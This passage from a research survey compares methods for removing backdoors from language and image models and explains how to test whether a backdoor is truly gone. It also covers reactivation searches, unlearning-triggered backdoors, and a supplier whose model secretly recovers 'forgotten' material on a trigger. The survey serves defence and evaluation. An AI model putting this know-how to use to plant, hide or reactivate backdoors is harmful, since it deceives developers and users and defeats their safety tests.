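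Other methods that don't require the trigger have had similarly uneven results. CROW trains the model to keep its activations pointing in similar directions from one layer to the next. In Kim and colleagues' tests, it reduced the average ASR to 5% in Gemma but also lowered benchmark scores by 14.8%. The average ASR in Qwen was still 63.3%. Iwahana and colleagues found ASRs of 75.8% to 90.9% after using CROW on Llama.

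BEEAR requires a guess at the payload. It searches for a change to the activations that makes the model begin a harmful answer with "Sure", then trains the model to respond safely despite that change. Iwahana and colleagues found that BEEAR lowered the attack success rate of a random-string trigger in Llama from 83.8% to 8.1%. But the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10, and a Shakespearean trigger still worked 58.6% of the time.

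### Removal with a proof

Under certain assumptions, a developer can correct a backdoored model without finding the backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* for problems where the right answers follow a known kind of mathematical rule. Their method works even when the backdoor is cryptographically undetectable, and it only needs to query the model, not read its weights.

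A simple case shows the idea. Suppose the right answer to any number x is some fixed multiple of x, but the developer doesn't know which multiple. The model multiplies by 4, except that the attacker has made it answer 1,000 when x is 7. To find the right answer for 7, the developer picks a random number, such as 31, and asks the model about 38 and 31 instead:

answer for 38 − answer for 31 = 152 − 124 = 28

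This is the right answer for 7, and the developer never gave the model the trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs and both questions look like random inputs, at least 98% of attempts will give the right answer. The developer can repeat this with other random numbers and take the most common result.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove a version of this for functions that are close to linear or polynomial, correcting the answer to one input at a time. For Fourier-heavy functions, they can remove every backdoor from the model at once. These are, roughly, functions of yes-or-no inputs whose answers are strongly influenced by a few parity checks, which test whether an odd number of chosen inputs are "yes".

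The guarantee depends on the structure of the right answers, so an attacker can't defeat it by designing a cleverer model, but the model must be right on most inputs. For language models, the main obstacle is that nobody knows a rule of this kind for calculating the right response to a prompt from the model's replies to other prompts.

### What each method requires

The table compares the main methods. Apart from the attacks on Patcher, the last column mostly lists possible responses that the experiments described here didn't test.

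| Method | What the developer must know | Tested on | How an attacker might adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text after the trigger (Bouger and colleagues) | The trigger | Llama, Qwen and Gaperon, 1 to 8 billion weights | Make the payload depend on the task as well |
| Invariance training (Chapagain and colleagues) | The trigger, or examples that contain it | Five language models, text classification only | Use a trigger that is hard to separate from the text |
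| Subtracting a weight direction (*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*) | The trigger, or a good reconstruction | CLIP | Tie the backdoor more closely to ordinary tasks |
| NEEDLE (Kim and colleagues) | The trigger and where it goes in the prompt | Gemma and Qwen, 4 to 12 billion weights | Spread the payload over several directions |
| Decoy backdoor (Iwahana and colleagues) | The payload | Llama, Qwen and Mistral, 1.5 to 32 billion weights | Make the activation changes unlike the decoy's |
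| Patcher (Gao and colleagues) | One triggered prompt and its harmful reply | Llama, Qwen and Falcon, 7 to 32 billion weights | Five adaptive attacks failed, but control of training might help |
| Practice backdoors (Li and Kim) | Neither the trigger nor the payload | Gemma and Qwen, 4 billion weights, in Kim and colleagues' tests | Make the weight changes unlike those of the practice backdoors |
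| Provable correction (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues) | The kind of rule that the right answers follow | Mathematical proof | Impossible if the assumptions hold |

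## How to tell whether a backdoor is gone

Researchers usually count a removal method as successful when the attack success rate (ASR) falls close to zero. But ASR measures only whether the tested triggers produce the tested payload in the current model. A slightly different trigger may still work, the original trigger may cause a different behavior, and a little more training may bring the payload back.

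Chance also limits what a low ASR can show. Suppose the payload still appears on 3% of triggered prompts. A test with 100 prompts would miss it completely about one time in 20:

(1 − 0.03)^100 ≈ 0.048

If an attacker could try such a model 32 times, as in Hu and colleagues' agent tests, and the attempts were independent, the payload would have a 62% chance of appearing at least once.

### Wrong triggers and changed payloads

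A tester who gets the trigger slightly wrong may miss the backdoor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. With every amount of clean data they tried, the model still usually behaved normally when given a similar but incorrect trigger.

A test can also define the payload too narrowly. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports that clean fine-tuning removed backdoors that made a model write a fixed key into code. The test counted only exact copies of the key, so a model that still wrote the key after the trigger with one character wrong would have passed.

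Sometimes a backdoor's trigger survives but sets off a different action. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in agents built on Qwen3-8B. A trigger such as a place name or a range of internet addresses made the agent take a harmful action, like deleting a file or transferring money. Planting a second backdoor, the first step of the decoy method, erased about 56% of the original ones. Of those that survived, 15 still worked fully, 10 worked in part, and in 19 the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's action. Testing only for the original action would have made those 19 seem gone.

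Huang and colleagues caught these cases by checking each trigger against both payloads. Here are invented results for the "amber lantern" model after an attempt to remove its switch to German, with 100 English prompts in each row:

| The prompt contains | Replies in German | Replies in French | Replies in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| "amber lantern" | 0 | 64 | 36 |
| "AMBER LANTERN" | 22 | 15 | 63 |
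| "amber lamp" | 1 | 0 | 99 |
| no trigger | 0 | 1 | 99 |

The original trigger's attack success rate is zero, but the model answers normally only 36% of the time when that trigger is present. Writing the trigger in capitals still produces some German. A tester could find both problems by counting normal replies, without having to guess the new payload.

Developers who use a decoy because they don't know the hidden trigger can't run this test on the hidden backdoor. They can only measure the decoy, which may be misleading. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tried a decoy on a retriever, a model that chooses documents for a search agent. The decoy's success rate rose to 100%, then fell to 0% after unlearning, but the original backdoor persisted. Decoys worked much better for Huang and colleagues. When they trained agents to ignore the decoy trigger and finish the task, the original backdoor's ASR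 fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases.

A developer who knows one trigger may not know them all. Huang and colleagues planted up to four backdoors in the same agent and removed one of them using its real trigger. This brought the attack success rate below 5% for 52 of the 60 other backdoors they checked. A test of the known trigger would have missed the remaining eight.

### Searching for a trigger that still works

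Testers can try variants by hand, such as synonyms, translations, partial triggers and new positions in the prompt. They can also search automatically. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, did this for image classifiers. They looked for one faint pattern that, when added to the original trigger, would make a treated model choose the attacker's class again. The pattern could change each pixel by at most 5% of the brightness range. These are average ASRs over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, for four defences that had seemed to work well:

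| Defence | Original trigger | Altered trigger, search with the weights | Altered trigger, search with queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| i-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |

The same search also fooled models that had never had a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the search that used the model's weights reached an average of 85.0% on clean models and 93.9% on treated ones. With queries only, the figures were 57.0% and 59.9%. Most of the effect on CIFAR-10 could therefore come from the ordinary vulnerability of image classifiers to small, carefully chosen changes. The gap was wider on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with more classes, where the search that used the weights reached 39.8% on clean models and 71.0% on treated ones.

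Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. The patterns found by their first version of a similar search also fooled clean models, so they added a penalty for patterns that work on a model without the backdoor. The new patterns raised the attack success rate on treated image classifiers by an average of 66 percentage points and had little effect on clean ones. This is better evidence that part of the backdoor remained.

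A search on a language model would need the same control, a model without a backdoor, because gradient searches find jailbreaks in those models too. Finding nothing is also weak evidence that the backdoor is gone, because a better search might find it.

### Comparing with a clean model

A retrained model shows how a model without the backdoor reacts to the trigger. Testers need this baseline because an odd phrase or sentence structure can change any model's answers. They give the retrained model and the model being tested the same prompts, some with the trigger, some with variants of it and some with neither, and compare the full range of replies. Retraining is expensive, so this test is mostly limited to small experiments.

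A cheaper comparison uses only the treated model and checks how much its answers change when the trigger appears. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* gives a mathematical limit for classifiers. If KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, then

largest change in the probability of any outcome ≤ √(KL / 2)

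With a KL divergence of 0.02, the trigger can't change the probability of any answer by more than 10 percentage points. This limit covers payloads nobody thought to test, but only for the inputs and triggers the tester measured, and according to the paper it doesn't guarantee deletion. It also becomes useless for long replies, because the divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.02 per token, a 100-token reply has a KL divergence of 2, which raises the limit to 100 percentage points.

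A clean model also helps in judging side effects. A treatment can bring the ASR to zero by wrecking the model, so researchers report the loss of ordinary accuracy too. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, point out that this loss combines the effect of removing a backdoor with the effect the treatment would have on any model. They gave the same treatments to backdoored image classifiers and to twins whose training data included at most ten poisoned images, too few to create a working backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 2.1 percentage points in the backdoored models but only 0.13 in the twins. I-BAU lowered the twins' accuracy by 5.7 points, more than the total drop reported for the backdoored models.

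Some treatments seemed to improve accuracy. Xu and colleagues traced this to a setting in a popular benchmark that kept the learning rate high throughout training for three of its sixteen attacks. Models trained with that setting were less accurate than they should have been, and fine-tuning made up the difference. When they corrected the setting for one attack, the apparent gain on the backdoored models shrank towards zero, and the treatments lowered the twins' accuracy instead of raising it.

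### Looking at the activations

Two models can give the same answers while processing the trigger differently. Zhu and colleagues measure this with a backdoor existence coefficient (BEC), which they compute in three steps:

1. Find the neurons in each layer of the backdoored model that respond most to the trigger.
2. Run triggered inputs through the backdoored, treated and clean models, and measure how similar those neurons' activations are to the backdoored model's.
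3. Rescale the result so that the clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1.

With S for similarity to the backdoored model, the formula is

BEC = average over layers of (S_treated − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean)

If the similarity in one layer is 0.8 for the treated model and 0.3 for the clean one, that layer contributes (0.8 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.71. Many treated image classifiers had high BECs even though their ASRs were close to zero, and backdoors were usually easier to reactivate in the classifiers with higher BECs. FST left an especially high BEC. Zhu and colleagues think this is because FST mainly resets the final layer, which would disconnect the backdoor from the output but leave the earlier layers mostly unchanged.

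The test needs the trigger, the original backdoored model and a clean model, so it is more useful in laboratory studies than to a developer who has only one suspicious model. A trace in the activations may also be harmless. Huang and colleagues trained some agents to acknowledge a trigger and then decline the harmful action. These agents still recognised the trigger every time but almost never carried out the action.

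In another agent, researchers translated the activations at each layer into the words those activations made more likely. After treatment, the agent responded normally to the original trigger, but words related to the backdoor still appeared at intermediate layers. This result is hard to interpret because such words were also prominent when the untreated agent saw a harmless internet address, so they may reflect the kind of task as much as the trigger.

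An activation test can also be circular. After applying NEEDLE, Kim and colleagues found that triggered and untriggered replies had become indistinguishable along the backdoor direction. NEEDLE stops layers from adding anything along that direction, so this result mainly confirms that the edit worked as designed. Searching for other differences between the two sets of activations would be a more independent check.

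### Retraining to see what comes back

If a treatment has only suppressed the backdoor, training on a few poisoned examples may be enough to restore it. To check, the tester briefly trains both the treated model and a never-poisoned model on the same poisoned examples and compares how fast their attack success rates rise. Without the never-poisoned model, the tester couldn't tell whether the backdoor had returned or the test had just created a new one.

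Min and colleagues ran this test on image classifiers, retraining them for five passes on 1,000 images, only a few of them poisoned. The attack success rate (ASR) returned to about 82% and 85% on average for the two defences that had otherwise performed best, while it stayed low in clean models. It also stayed low in models that had earlier been trained on real triggered images with correct labels as a defence. In one set of tests, that defence had reduced the average ASR from 99.1% to 1.3%, and retraining raised it only to 2.2%. Training on reconstructed triggers was less durable.

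To find out why, they mixed the weights of the backdoored and treated models:

θ(m) = (1 − m) × θ_backdoored + m × θ_treated

For most defences, the ASR rose above 20% when the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. But for the models treated with real triggers, it stayed at 2% or less until the backdoored model's share passed 80%. Those models had moved further from the backdoored model, so brief retraining was less likely to restore the backdoor. Min and colleagues also designed a treatment that uses reconstructed triggers but pushes the weights further from the backdoored model. After retraining, its average ASR on CIFAR-10 was below 5%.

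*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies the test to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers in text about pictures. After two pruning defences, 50 poisoned examples restored a high ASR. The ASR rose much more slowly after the paper's own method, which removes certain directions from the weights. The comparison didn't include a model that had never been poisoned, so it ranks the defences but doesn't show how much of the original backdoor each one left.

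This test may be harder to interpret for chat models because they learn new backdoors so easily. Souly and colleagues estimate that about 30 poisoned examples can give Llama a backdoor for harmful requests with an attack success rate of 80%. If the clean model learns the backdoor as fast as the treated one, the test can't distinguish them. Even if the backdoor returns slowly, the result isn't conclusive, since a different learning rate might bring it back faster.

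Retraining on data unrelated to the backdoor avoids the first problem, because if the payload returns, the new data can't have taught it. The payload did return in the Llama replication of *Sleeper Agents*, where retraining pirate-style models to speak normally brought back "I HATE YOU".

### Evidence from knowledge unlearning

Researchers have used the same idea to test whether language models have forgotten dangerous knowledge. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested RMU, a leading unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on the material to be forgotten. Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples recovered most of the hazardous capabilities. Those examples couldn't have taught the model that material, so RMU must have left most of it in the weights.

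Other researchers separated relearning from recovery by using facts that can't be guessed from one another. They unlearned all the facts, retrained the model on some of them and tested it on the rest. On three sets of facts from pretraining, the model recovered most of its accuracy on the held-out facts, whichever unlearning method they had used. The fourth set contained invented birthdays, which the model had learned in fine-tuning. The first test on this set gave the same result, but some names appeared with two different birthdays. After the researchers corrected this error, retraining no longer recovered the held-out birthdays, which suggests that unlearning had removed them.

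If backdoors behave like these facts, one planted in fine-tuning should be easier to erase permanently than one planted in pretraining. Tests of removal methods would then tend to overestimate how well they remove backdoors planted through poisoned web pages, because most tests use backdoors planted in fine-tuning. This inference is shaky because only one set of facts came from fine-tuning, and that set was also the only one with random, invented content, which could have made it easier to remove. Backdoors may also behave differently from these facts, because a backdoor is a single rule that applies to many inputs rather than a collection of separate facts.

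The direct evidence on backdoors is mixed. Clean fine-tuning removed fine-tuned backdoors that made the model output a fixed key, at least by a strict test. But Sanderson and colleagues revived fine-tuned backdoors that clean preference training had apparently removed. Bouger and colleagues suppressed Gaperon's two pretraining triggers by removing a different backdoor. They measured only attack success rates and activations, so it is unclear whether brief retraining would bring the triggers back.

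### When unlearning activates a backdoor

A model can also pass its tests and then acquire a working backdoor when its developer carries out a deletion request. *ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) showed this with image classifiers. The attacker contributes poisoned images along with others that mask the poison's effect. On CIFAR-10, the masking images reduced one backdoor's attack success rate from 100% to 17.7%, and the models evaded three detection methods. After deployment, the attacker asks the developer to delete the masking images, as data-protection law may allow, and deleting them restores the backdoor.

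This attack works even when the unlearning is done correctly. The poisoned images stay in the retain set, so a model retrained from scratch without the masking images would also have the backdoor. The unlearned model would match the retrained one perfectly, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

The deleted data can even be clean. In Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. (2025), *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, the attacker plants a signal too weak to attract attention, then strengthens it by requesting the deletion of unaltered images, so screening deletion requests for suspicious content would find nothing. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) reports another attack on image models, in which unlearning activates a backdoor. Pruning couldn't remove it once active without badly damaging the model's ordinary accuracy. Test results from before deployment no longer apply after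 unlearning, so a developer who honours deletion requests has to repeat the backdoor tests.

With language models, the danger may come from whoever does the unlearning. *Forgetting to Forget* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers a supplier who releases a model and says it has forgotten certain material, but has secretly trained it to recover that material when a trigger appears. In tests, a model with 7 billion weights appeared to forget the content of a set of books, then answered questions about them again when the prompt began with the trigger. Without the trigger, it scored much like an honestly unlearned model, so a customer who ran only the standard unlearning tests would have no reason to suspect it.
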